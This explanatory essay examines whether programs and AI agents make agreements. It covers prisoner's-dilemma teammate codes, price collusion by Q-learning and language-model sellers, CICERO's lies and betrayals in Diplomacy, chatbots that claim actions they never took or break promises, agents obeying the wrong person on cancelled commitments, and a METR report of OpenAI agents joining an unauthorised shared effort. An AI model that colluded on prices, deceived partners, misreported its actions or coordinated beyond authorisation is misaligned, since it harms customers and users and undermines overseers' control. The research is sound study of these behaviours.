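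A player that tossed a coin for each move would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching a given series of five moves, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a series of ten. If all 111 other entries had played at random, a five-move test would have accepted three or four of them on average. Real strategies are not random, so Rogers and colleagues tested the possible codes on a set of well-known strategies and chose those that worked best.

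With a longer code, programs mistake fewer strangers for teammates, but when there is noise they also fail to recognise their teammates more often. Two programs recognise one another only if both play the whole code correctly. If one move in ten goes wrong, as in the noisy tournaments, the chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for a five-move code and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for a ten-move code.

Rogers and colleagues solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. The simplest code repeats everything three times, so the receiver can go by the majority if one copy is wrong. The team used more efficient codes. Its 2004 opening had seven moves and could tolerate one mistake by each player, and its 2005 opening had fifteen moves and could tolerate three. The table gives the odds for a single code, calculated with the paper's formulas.

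| Opening | A random player passes | Two teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|
| **5 moves, no mistakes allowed** | 1 in 32 | 35% |
| **10 moves, no mistakes allowed** | 1 in 1,024 | 12% |
| **7 moves, one mistake allowed** | 1 in 16 | 72% |
| **15 moves, three mistakes allowed** | 1 in 32 | 89% |

A stranger can easily pass the seven-move code by accident because it accepts eight of the 128 possible openings. Each team also had separate codes for its leader and its ordinary members, which doubled the chance that a stranger would match one.

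Southampton programs took the top three places in 2004. In the league without noise, the winner scored 117,057 points and the best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611. The winning leader in the noisy league played tit-for-tat against programs outside its team, so its advantage came from its teammates. Nick Jennings, who led the group, told Grossman that about 20 programs would have been enough.

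The ordinary members scored 0 a round against the leader, but they sacrificed less overall than that score suggests. Rogers and colleagues simulated noisy tournaments with one leader, four ordinary members and 18 outsiders. The ordinary members averaged about 2.29 a round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider, because they kept cooperating with each other when noise had ended cooperation in other matches. A self-interested player might therefore have benefited from joining, although it would still have had no reason to let the leader exploit it.

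### Whether the programs agreed

The programs arguably had an agreement of their own. Each sent a signal, checked for the other's and cooperated only if it found it. In the basic design, they then cooperated unconditionally, but the programs that Rogers and colleagues entered kept checking that a supposed teammate behaved like one, allowing for some noise, and defected if it did not. No person intervened during a match. Similarly, two members of a secret society who exchange a handshake and then do business on members' terms have an agreement, even if neither wrote the society's rules.

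However, members of a society have accepted its rules and can resign. The programs were more like two couriers carrying the halves of a torn banknote. If the halves fit, each courier knows that the same people sent them both, and hands over the parcel as instructed. The people who tore the note must have agreed on this arrangement, but the couriers need not have agreed to anything with each other.

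Slany and Kienreich's own team is a slightly better candidate. Its leader checked from time to time that its helper was genuine, and used two moves in each check to signal how long it would be until the next one. The leader drew the interval at random from four possibilities, so nobody had decided in advance what it would be in a particular match. The two programs settled that between themselves, but only in the sense that the leader set the interval and the helper received it. The helper could not object or propose another.

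In a 2005 league that allowed only one entry per team, two weak programs seemed to be sacrificing themselves to help the winner, which looked like secret collusion. Slany and Kienreich then found that both programs had done the same for their own entry, OmegaTitForTat, although they had arranged no collusion. OmegaTitForTat's attempts to restore cooperation had apparently happened to trigger the other programs' exploitable behaviour. Slany and Kienreich concluded that nobody can prove collusion from the moves if the trigger is something a sensible program might do anyway. They also claim that no general method could identify collusion in every possible set of programs, though it can be easy to identify in particular cases, especially when the designers have described it in a paper.

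It is more natural to say that OmegaTitForTat was lucky with those two programs than that it had an agreement with them, though it would have had one if moves alone were enough. The Southampton programs differed from it because people had planned their cooperation.

Suppose an outsider gets hold of the Southampton code and enters a program that plays the leader's opening and then defects. The ordinary members will sacrifice themselves to it as they do for their real leader, so the outsider takes advantage of an agreement he has not joined. The case is less clear if he copies an ordinary member completely, including its sacrifices. His program then does everything the original does, so if the originals have an agreement with one another, the copy must be a party to it. Yet he could withdraw it before the tournament without wronging the Southampton researchers, who may not know he exists. A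 researcher who secretly removed the group's own programs would have let the others down. This difference between people whose programs are identical is the best reason to say that the agreement was between the researchers.

If the outsider told the researchers about his copy and they kept their own programs in the tournament because of it, he and they might then have a tacit agreement, even though no code had changed.

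### When retaliation is enough

Programs without a shared designer can still cooperate if each has more to lose from retaliation than it could gain by defecting. Under permanent retaliation, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It may be less than 1 because the player is impatient, or because the game might end. With the usual scores, the two options are worth:

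Cooperate for good: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Defect now and for good: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

At exactly one half, both options are worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14.

Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly, so cooperation requires more patient players. A single defection earns the other player 5 and then 0, so it gains them nothing if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

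These conditions show that cooperation can last once it has started, but two players who always defect also have no reason to change. The calculation requires only that each player expects the other's reaction or has learned from experience that defecting leaves it worse off, not that either has accepted anything.

### Programs that learn to set prices

Economists apply the same reasoning to rival sellers. The best-known simulations are by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*. Later studies have reused their market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells

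q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The table gives the profits that follow from the formula, with the row seller's first.

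| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.47** | 22, 22 | 37, 12 |
| **Charge 1.92** | 12, 37 | 34, 34 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A seller whose rival charges 1.92 can earn even more, 41, by charging about 1.66. If the rival then returned to the competitive price permanently, a seller would keep the high price only if it valued the next period's earnings at about 0.4 or more of the current period's.

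Calvano and colleagues' sellers used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit, now and later, each price will bring in each situation. After every period, it adjusts the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *a* is the speed of learning. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. If each seller can choose from 15 prices, as in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a program that remembers only the last pair of prices has to learn 15 estimates for each of 225 situations, or 3,375 in all.

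The programs learned to keep prices and profits above the competitive level. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), they did so with strategies that resemble reward and punishment. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices of its own, and this punishment faded over several periods. If this is right, the sellers had something that worked like an agreement, although no common designer had planned it and they exchanged no messages.

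Critics doubt that punishment explains the high prices. A Q-learning program learns only what the price it charged earned, not what a lower price would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that when programs that count only current earnings also calculated what every other price would have earned, their prices fell to the competitive level. Retaliation cannot deter a program that ignores future earnings, so its high prices must have come from gaps in what it had learned. Other researchers have obtained high prices from algorithms that cannot punish, or have traced high prices to the way programs experiment or to errors that two programs make together because they are learning at the same time.

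Calvano's group replied in a later paper that the original programs do collude, because they react to price cuts and because the result depends on how much weight they give to future profit. Both tests are sensible. If the programs keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, they should stop doing so when future profit counts for little, whereas a simple failure to find a better price need not depend on the role of future profit.

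Q-learning programs may also be impractical for firms. They need long training, during which a firm would lose money, and competitors can exploit them easily. Language models come already trained, so these objections do not apply to them in the same way.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself the period before. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The models could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

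All the models had instructions to maximise long-run profit, but the rest of the wording varied. One version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. The researchers ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices under the first version were much higher, sometimes above even 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's. The models with the first version always answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price would usually bring more sales, so they were not simply ignorant about undercutting.

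The researchers also told some models to prefer profit sooner. Theory suggests this should make high prices harder to sustain, but the average price hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because someone can prefer money today and still value tomorrow's money 90% as much.

Newer models behave similarly, though less consistently. Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

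| Model and instructions | Runs | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, undercutting mentioned** | 21 | 1.69 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting mentioned, earlier profit preferred** | 12 | 1.69 |
| **GPT-5.2, profitability stressed** | 21 | 1.79 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, profitability stressed** | 7 | 1.73 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, profitability stressed, with warning** | 7 | 1.58 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting mentioned** | 7 | 1.40 |
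| **DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting mentioned, with warning** | 7 | 1.45 |

When profitability was stressed, all seven DeepSeek runs ended above the competitive price without the warning, and six did with it. A simulated penalty that grew with persistent overcharging worked better, bringing the average down to 1.51, although the models saw only their reduced profits and not the rule behind them. Garra also added a third seller that picked its prices at random. The other two could not threaten it or reach an understanding with it, and they charged less than the competitive price for that market. But an additional competitor normally lowers prices, so this does not show that the two had an understanding before.

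*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a much stronger effect of instructions. Pairs of similar, patient models kept prices high. This tendency was weaker when the models differed, though a difference in size alone did not weaken it. When the researchers told the models to avoid collusion, prices fell to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below what competing sellers would charge. The models apparently stopped pursuing their own profits as well as colluding, even though an honest competitor is free to seek profit.

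In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models acting as sellers chose how much of several products to sell and divided the products between them, again without direct communication or instructions to do so. This division could be a convention, since which seller takes which product may be as arbitrary as the letters that language models settled on in the naming game.

### Whether the models punish each other

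Because language models write notes, researchers can check those notes for signs that the models expect retaliation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 notes, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced a model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, its price was 0.039 higher on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. They had erased the other notes both times, so the difference must come from what the sentences said.

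This is better evidence of an expectation than anything in a Q-learning table, because the sentence describes what the competitor might do and the model acts accordingly. But the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It also shows only that the model expects retaliation, not that the other model would retaliate.

Fish and colleagues looked at how each model's price followed its competitor's. When the prompt stressed profitability, a 10-cent price cut by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the model in the next period, and the effect then faded gradually. When the prompt mentioned undercutting, the immediate response was about 0.2 cents. They consider this consistent with reward and punishment.

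But a seller with no intention of punishing its rival would also respond to a price cut by lowering its own price. In this market, a seller maximizing today's profit against its rival's last price would answer a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. The models' responses are smaller than that, so they could be a weak form of ordinary competition. Garra's results also support this interpretation, because DeepSeek-V3.1 responded more strongly to its competitor with the wording that produced lower prices, so responsiveness alone doesn't keep prices high.

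*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes the general objection that collusion depends on how sellers would react to a price cut, which prices alone cannot reveal. If two sellers always charge a high price, nobody learns how one would respond if the other undercut it. The paper notes that for language models, researchers have so far inferred punishment for price cuts from correlations, from what the models write and from implanted plans. A more direct test would force one seller to cut its price and check whether the other's response made the cut unprofitable.

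### Whether undercutting wrongs anyone

If such a test showed that two language models reliably punished each other's price cuts, the models would have an arrangement that each could rely on, even if no one at either firm had planned it. A merchant who tells a model to protect profitability may not be thinking about her competitors at all. The Southampton programs, by contrast, cooperated by following a plan that people had made.

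A model still wouldn't necessarily owe its competitor a high price, because punishment can make a price cut costly even if the competitor has no right to complain about it. The economist Dilip Abreu showed that sellers can sustain high prices by punishing both those who cut prices and those who fail to punish. A seller in his model joins in only because refusing would cost it more, as someone might obey a gang, although the arrangement looks very much like a duty to enforce the rules.

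Researchers could look for something closer to an obligation by varying the reason for a price cut. They could tell a model that its competitor's costs had fallen, that a typing error had produced the low price, or that the competitor had given notice a week before. People with an agreement usually care about excuses and warnings, even when the loss is the same. If the model punished all these cuts alike, as tit-for-tat would, it would only be protecting its profits. If it let the typing error pass, it might only have predicted that the price would soon rise again, so researchers would also have to hold that prediction constant.

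The clearest commitment in this work was to a customer rather than a competitor. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers if she used it to set prices, and it said it would not. She might feel misled if her prices then turned out to be well above the competitive level. But ChatGPT had described collusion as setting prices in collaboration with competitors, and a model that never communicates with them could charge those prices without colluding in that sense.

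## Tests of talking agents that make and break promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers on the eve of the First World War. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all issue their orders at once. An attack often needs another player's support, so players spend much of the game promising each other help, but they are free to break their promises. Unlike programs that communicate only through prices, Diplomacy players say what they will do, and everyone can see minutes later whether they did it.

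### How CICERO chose its words

In 2022, Meta anonymously entered a program called CICERO in an online Diplomacy league. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. A turn went like this:

1. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose a move for CICERO.
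2. The language model wrote a message to fit that move, together with a move for the recipient that was both plausible and good for CICERO.
3. Filters rejected messages that were nonsensical, strategically poor or inconsistent with the plan.
4. Whenever CICERO sent or received a message, the planner chose again.
5. At the end of the turn, CICERO played its latest plan.

CICERO's language model learned from about 40,000 human games of Diplomacy, a game in which people lie. The researchers therefore paired each training message with the moves that the conversation suggested, rather than the moves its author went on to make. Pairing messages with the actual moves would have taught the model to write "I'll support you" while the planner prepared an attack. A second model predicted the suggested moves, and the researchers trained it only on turns in which a lie detector had found no lie about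 the player's orders. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of CICERO's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan.

### A lie or a change of plan

CICERO's makers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called it an expert liar. In one game, CICERO played France and arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this and that they could attack. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the person playing Russia asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to attack first.

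Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment has two parts. It must be honest when the agent makes it, and the agent must then keep it. The two can come apart:

| | The agent does what it said | The agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **It planned to do it when it spoke** | A kept promise | A broken promise, but no lie |
| **It planned something else when it spoke** | A lie, though the agent ends up keeping the promise | A lie and a broken promise |

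CICERO's design was aimed at the bottom row. It did little about the top right-hand cell, because the planner could change the move after every message. The attack on Russia may belong in that cell. If CICERO was planning peace when it agreed to peace, it did not lie, but Russia had still relied on the agreement. Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, a person who had given that assurance would still be bound by it after changing his mind, and should at least have warned Russia. None of the five steps made CICERO send a warning, and sending one would have spoiled its attack.

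Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case cannot be a change of mind, because CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. They are probably right, but the transcript alone cannot prove it. CICERO replanned after every message, so it could have switched to defending England and back again within a few minutes. Ruling this out would require checking the plans it stored at the time. Even if the reassurance was sincere, England could hardly have relied on an intention that lasted for one message.

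CICERO's promises about later turns were even less grounded in its own planning. The planner chose only the move for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the later ones. So if CICERO agreed to keep its fleets out of a region for the next two years of the game, the message was based on a guess about what a person might do rather than on any decision CICERO had made.

Some of CICERO's false statements had nothing to do with moves. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Matching messages to planned moves could not prevent this. CICERO probably stored nothing about its absence that would count as believing the statement was false. If so, the statement was false but not a lie.

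*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies CICERO as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, whatever its makers intended. This is a sensible way to assess a risk, but it groups sincere promises that the agent later breaks with lies. It also leaves open whether CICERO wronged anyone. Poker players who fall for a bluff are not wronged, and everyone who plays Diplomacy knows that allies may attack. The game is therefore better evidence about whether agents are reliable than about what they owe others.

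### Twenty-four games against people

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and said whether they thought each message they received was a lie. Separately, software translated the messages into moves and flagged a broken commitment whenever a player announced a move and then didn't order it.

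CICERO won 20 of the games. The researchers report 27,665 messages in total, but their counts for each kind of sender and recipient, shown in the table, add up to 41 more. The table gives lies as a share of the messages people sent to that kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Sender said it was a lie | Recipient suspected a lie |
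|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CICERO to a person** | 6,960 | 0.8% | – | 14.4% |
| **CICERO to CICERO** | 13,319 | 0.6% | – | – |
| **Person to CICERO** | 5,151 | 1.2% | 5.3% | – |
| **Person to person** | 2,276 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.1% |

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the software flagged CICERO less often than it flagged people. They judged poorly, suspecting 162 messages from other people but catching only 5 of the 45 real lies. Random guessing at the same rate would have caught about 3.

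Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than CICERO, but their figures for broken commitments only weakly support this. CICERO sent about twice as many messages per player as people did, which lowers its rate per message. Per game, the software flagged about 1.3 broken commitments for each copy of CICERO and about 1.4 for each person. Only about half of the flags were correct, and the software missed nearly three in ten of the commitments that players broke. It also could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. Several of Park and colleagues' examples are of that kind, so both studies can be right.

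One of the researchers, Jonathan May, was blunter about CICERO's messages. "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing," he told Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*. His description is hard to reconcile with the messages that CICERO generated from its own plans, but it could be true of what the program said about alliances and later turns. CICERO's success didn't depend much on talking. In 180 games between copies of the program, those that exchanged meaningful messages did hardly better than those that exchanged random messages from old games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

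### General-purpose models at the same board

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had ordinary language models play without any special training. To measure promise-breaking, they followed four models that played France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise in France's negotiations, and another judged whether France's next orders kept it. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. They varied more by type of promise, as these percentages show:

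| Model | To stay neutral | Not to attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10 | 19 | 60 | 66 |
| **Qwen3** | 25 | 34 | 62 | 74 |
| **Mistral Small** | 23 | 29 | 78 | 76 |
| **Kimi K2** | 30 | 49 | 62 | 72 |

These rates are not comparable with CICERO's, which look far better but are shares of all messages rather than of promises.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Invalid orders are another explanation for part of the pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing but must give a correct order to support a unit, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. GPT-4o, which judged whether promises were kept, counted a failure to act as a breach, so some of the apparent betrayals must have been failed attempts to help. Errors on that scale could not explain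 why at least two thirds of the promises of support were not kept. However, GPT-4o was also an imperfect judge, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately in a check on 50 messages.

### Promises that nothing could keep

A Diplomacy player who promises support can usually give it. The empty promises that Tang and colleagues measured were impossible from the start, for at least one of three reasons:

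- The chatbot has no means of performing the action. It says "I'll email you the summary" but has no email tool.
- The action falls at a time when the chatbot will not be running, and it has no scheduler.
- Somebody else must act, and the chatbot cannot pass on the request.

Two related failures are treated separately. In one, a chatbot claims to have done something it hasn't, such as saying "Reminder set" when it set no reminder. In the other, it has the right tool and promises to act, but never uses the tool.

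The researchers gave 293 requests to four small models that anyone can download and run, and to OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one of these failures. For the middle column, the instructions also stated that the model runs only when the user sends a message, cannot contact anyone and does not remember past conversations.

| Model | No tools | No tools, limits stated | With a scheduler |
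|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5 9B** | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| **Ministral 3 14B** | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. It also judged every model, including itself, so its own score should be read with some caution. Human annotators found it called replies empty too readily. Even if all such disagreements were decided in the small models' favour, at least 31.5% of their responses without tools would still have failed.

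It is less certain how often this happens to real users. The researchers wrote about half of the requests because public chat logs contained almost none that asked a chatbot to act later. The small models failed on 52% of the requests the researchers wrote and 26% of those taken from voice-assistant commands.

Stating the limits helped when there were no tools but made no difference when there was a scheduler. A stricter instruction, to use the right tool at once or say no, removed most failures when there were no tools, but with a scheduler it also made models refuse more reminders they could have set. Having the model rewrite any reply the checker flagged caused fewer needless refusals than the stricter instruction. It worked by removing the promise, so the user would at least know to set an alarm.

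### Telling a lie from a mistake

A chatbot may promise to act later because it has no information about when it runs, much as a new hotel receptionist might promise a wake-up call without knowing that the hotel has stopped offering them. When the instructions stated plainly that the models could not act later, the small models' failure rate fell from 46% to 25%, which suggests that missing information explains many of the empty promises. The remaining failures occurred even though the models had been given that information.

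A researcher could compare a model's statements to users with its answers under neutral questioning, by giving it the same instructions in a separate conversation and asking, "Will you be running at nine tomorrow morning?" If it answers yes, its promise of a reminder was an error. If it reliably answers no but still promises users reminders, those promises conflict with its own answer. Someone who thinks that models have beliefs and make assertions could then call "Reminder set" a lie on Green and Michel's broader definition. It need not be a lie on the usual definition, because the model may only have learned that people answer such requests with a cheerful yes.

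A model can answer the same question differently when the wording changes, so a researcher would have to ask a neutral question in several ways and count only answers that stayed the same. Promises about the model's own future choices are harder to test. If a model playing France promises to support Germany, a neutral question about its next move may produce only another prediction, which the model could abandon as easily as the promise. CICERO was unusually easy to examine because it stored a plan that researchers could compare with each message, while a language model has no such record unless it writes one.

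Tang and colleagues mention other studies from 2026 in which the model could have kept its promises. Models accepted instructions about how to work and broke them in the same turn, and in strategic games they broke public promises when doing so benefited them. Their later conduct shows that they broke the promises, but finding out whether the promises were ever sincere would still require something like neutral questioning.

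### Who can cancel a promise

Suppose Alice asks an office assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it says it will. Her colleague Bob then tells it not to bother. If the assistant owes the booking to Alice, Bob cannot cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests whether language models respect this. Under its rules, only Alice, anyone she names, and anyone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant. Outranking Alice does not by default give Bob that power. If Bob says Alice no longer needs the room, the assistant should ask her, and if he says the room is closed, it should check whether that is true.

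An assistant can wrongly book the room after Alice has cancelled, or wrongly drop the promise because Bob said so. An assistant that always booked the room would avoid the second error, so the researchers measured both. They also measured how often models dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. In each cell, the first percentage is for models without a policy, and the second is for models given a paragraph explaining who may cancel.

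| Model | Dropped it though nobody cancelled | Went ahead after a valid cancellation | Dropped it on an invalid cancellation, without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5 9B** | 8 / 6 | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 8 / 6 | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 64 / 67 | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 31 / 25 | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 36 / 28 | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 |
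| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 |

Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation but booked the room anyway a few turns later, seemingly because they had lost track of it. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled, so it was mostly forgetting too. Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track but deferred to whoever spoke. Without a policy, when a colleague like Bob cancelled the promise directly, Qwen3.8 27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with Alice first when a colleague gave a hint, but it tended to accept a hint from her manager.

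In runs without a policy, five of the six models also obeyed Bob at least two thirds of the time when he said to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8% of runs.

The researchers then gave the models different pieces of information to find the cause of each error. One sentence saying that a promise belongs to the person who received it cut GPT-6.1 Sol's invalid releases from 28% to 7%. A note that the booking was an open commitment to Alice also reduced invalid releases in most models, but it raised the rate at which Gemma went ahead after valid cancellations from 53% to 74%. The note still called the commitment open after Alice had cancelled it. When the researchers added her cancellation to the note, Gemma went ahead 32% of the time.

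A model can keep such notes itself. With a ledger of which promises still stood, Gemma almost stopped acting on cancelled ones, but without a policy on who could change them, it recorded most invalid cancellations as valid. GPT-6 Luna gained most from having both, handling 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

These results bear on whether a program can treat an obligation as directed, meaning owed to a particular person, here Alice. GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost perfectly, but only after the operator had explained the rule. A person who had promised Alice would normally know without an office policy that Bob couldn't release him, although he might reasonably take Bob's word about something as minor as a room. The researchers also wrote the promise into the conversation, in the same words every time, so the models were more like a clerk who takes over a colleague's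 appointments than someone who has just made a promise.

### Joining in

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and joined a shared effort that OpenAI had not authorised.

Someone can join a shared effort without making an agreement. A passer-by who joins a crowd searching for a lost child shares its aim, but he can go home when he likes. If he calls out "I'll take the north bank", the others will search elsewhere, and they can complain if he then wanders off. An agent that reads a message and acts on it because this suits its own task is no more committed than the passer-by was before he spoke. An agent that accepts a share of the work, so that others leave that share to it, has done something much more like agreeing.

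The number of agents doesn't help to decide between these descriptions, because copies of one model may respond alike to the same message without relying on one another. It would be more useful to know what happened when an agent stopped taking part. If it gave notice, or others asked it to explain, the agents were at least behaving as people do when they have an agreement. If the others simply carried on, they may only have been using one another's messages as information.

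## Contract law: when a program's behaviour binds the person who uses it

A driver puts money into a machine at the entrance to a car park, and it gives her a ticket. She now has a contract with the owner, even if he doesn't know she is there. In common-law countries such as England and Singapore, whether two parties have a contract depends mainly on how each party's words and conduct would look to a reasonable person in the other's position, not on what either was thinking. Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract.

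The English judge Lord Denning explained in 1971 that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. The owner did his part when he switched the machine on, so nobody has to suppose that the machine agreed to anything. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment on contracts between trading programs, draws on this explanation and on a 2007 English case about insurance software. The software calculated quotes and issued policies according to criteria that the insurers had set. The English court held that a policy bound the insurer even while the insurer was unaware of it.

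### What the other side knew

Under an exception to the objective theory, someone who knows that an appearance of agreement is false cannot rely on it. A trickster who got Betty to sign a contract by making her think he wanted her autograph therefore cannot hold her to it. An honest stranger who saw only her signature might have a better claim under the objective theory, but on Gilbert's account Betty would still have agreed to nothing.

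The exception, which lawyers call unilateral mistake, is narrow. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a farmer sold oats to a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats and refused them when they turned out to be new. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that the trainer believed the oats were old. So the exception depends on what one party believes about the other's beliefs, and simple programs have no such beliefs.

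### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it. Its program took prices from other exchanges and placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with offers. B2C2, an English firm, traded on the exchange with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. B2C2's program based its prices on the 20 best orders it could find. In case there were too few, Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, although the usual rate was about 0.04.

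In April 2017, the following happened:

1. Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped placing orders. Somebody had disabled the alert that should have reported this.
2. Over the next few days, the market gradually emptied. B2C2's program ran short of orders to copy and used its fallback price.
3. One night, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
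4. The best price available was B2C2's.

In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. One customer's firm had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine sold 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible, and Quoine replied that the trades resulted from a mistake.

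Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. They held that a contract was formed when one program accepted another's offer, although no person knew of the trade or its terms. They also held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms. The programs had worked as designed, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. This mistake resembles the trainer's belief about the age of the oats, which did not affect what the farmer had promised.

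### Looking for knowledge in the programmer's mind

Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside on grounds of fairness if one party should have known of the other's mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority left open whether this requires a mistake about a term, so they still asked whether B2C2 had known, or should have known, that its customers were mistaken.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If only a person's knowledge at that moment counted, a firm that traded by program could never have the relevant knowledge, and the exception would not apply to it. A commentary on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019) made this point about the trial judgment and described the trial court's struggle to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

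The majority chose the programmer, arguing that a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, does only what its programmer has set it to do. One can therefore ask why the programmer designed it to make a particular offer. The trial judge had compared the program with a kitchen blender. The person who fills a blender and turns it on can explain why it is running, but the person who starts trading software may know nothing about the trades it will make.

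The majority treated the whole period from the writing of the program to the making of the contract as relevant. Someone who discovers that his program is profiting from other people's mistakes, and leaves it running for that reason, cannot rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

Boonen had chosen the fallback price partly to keep his program running and partly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had realised that an error might cause such a trade, but had not considered the possibility in detail. At 6.15 the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority held that the email did not show what he had known before the contracts were made, because they already existed when he sent it.

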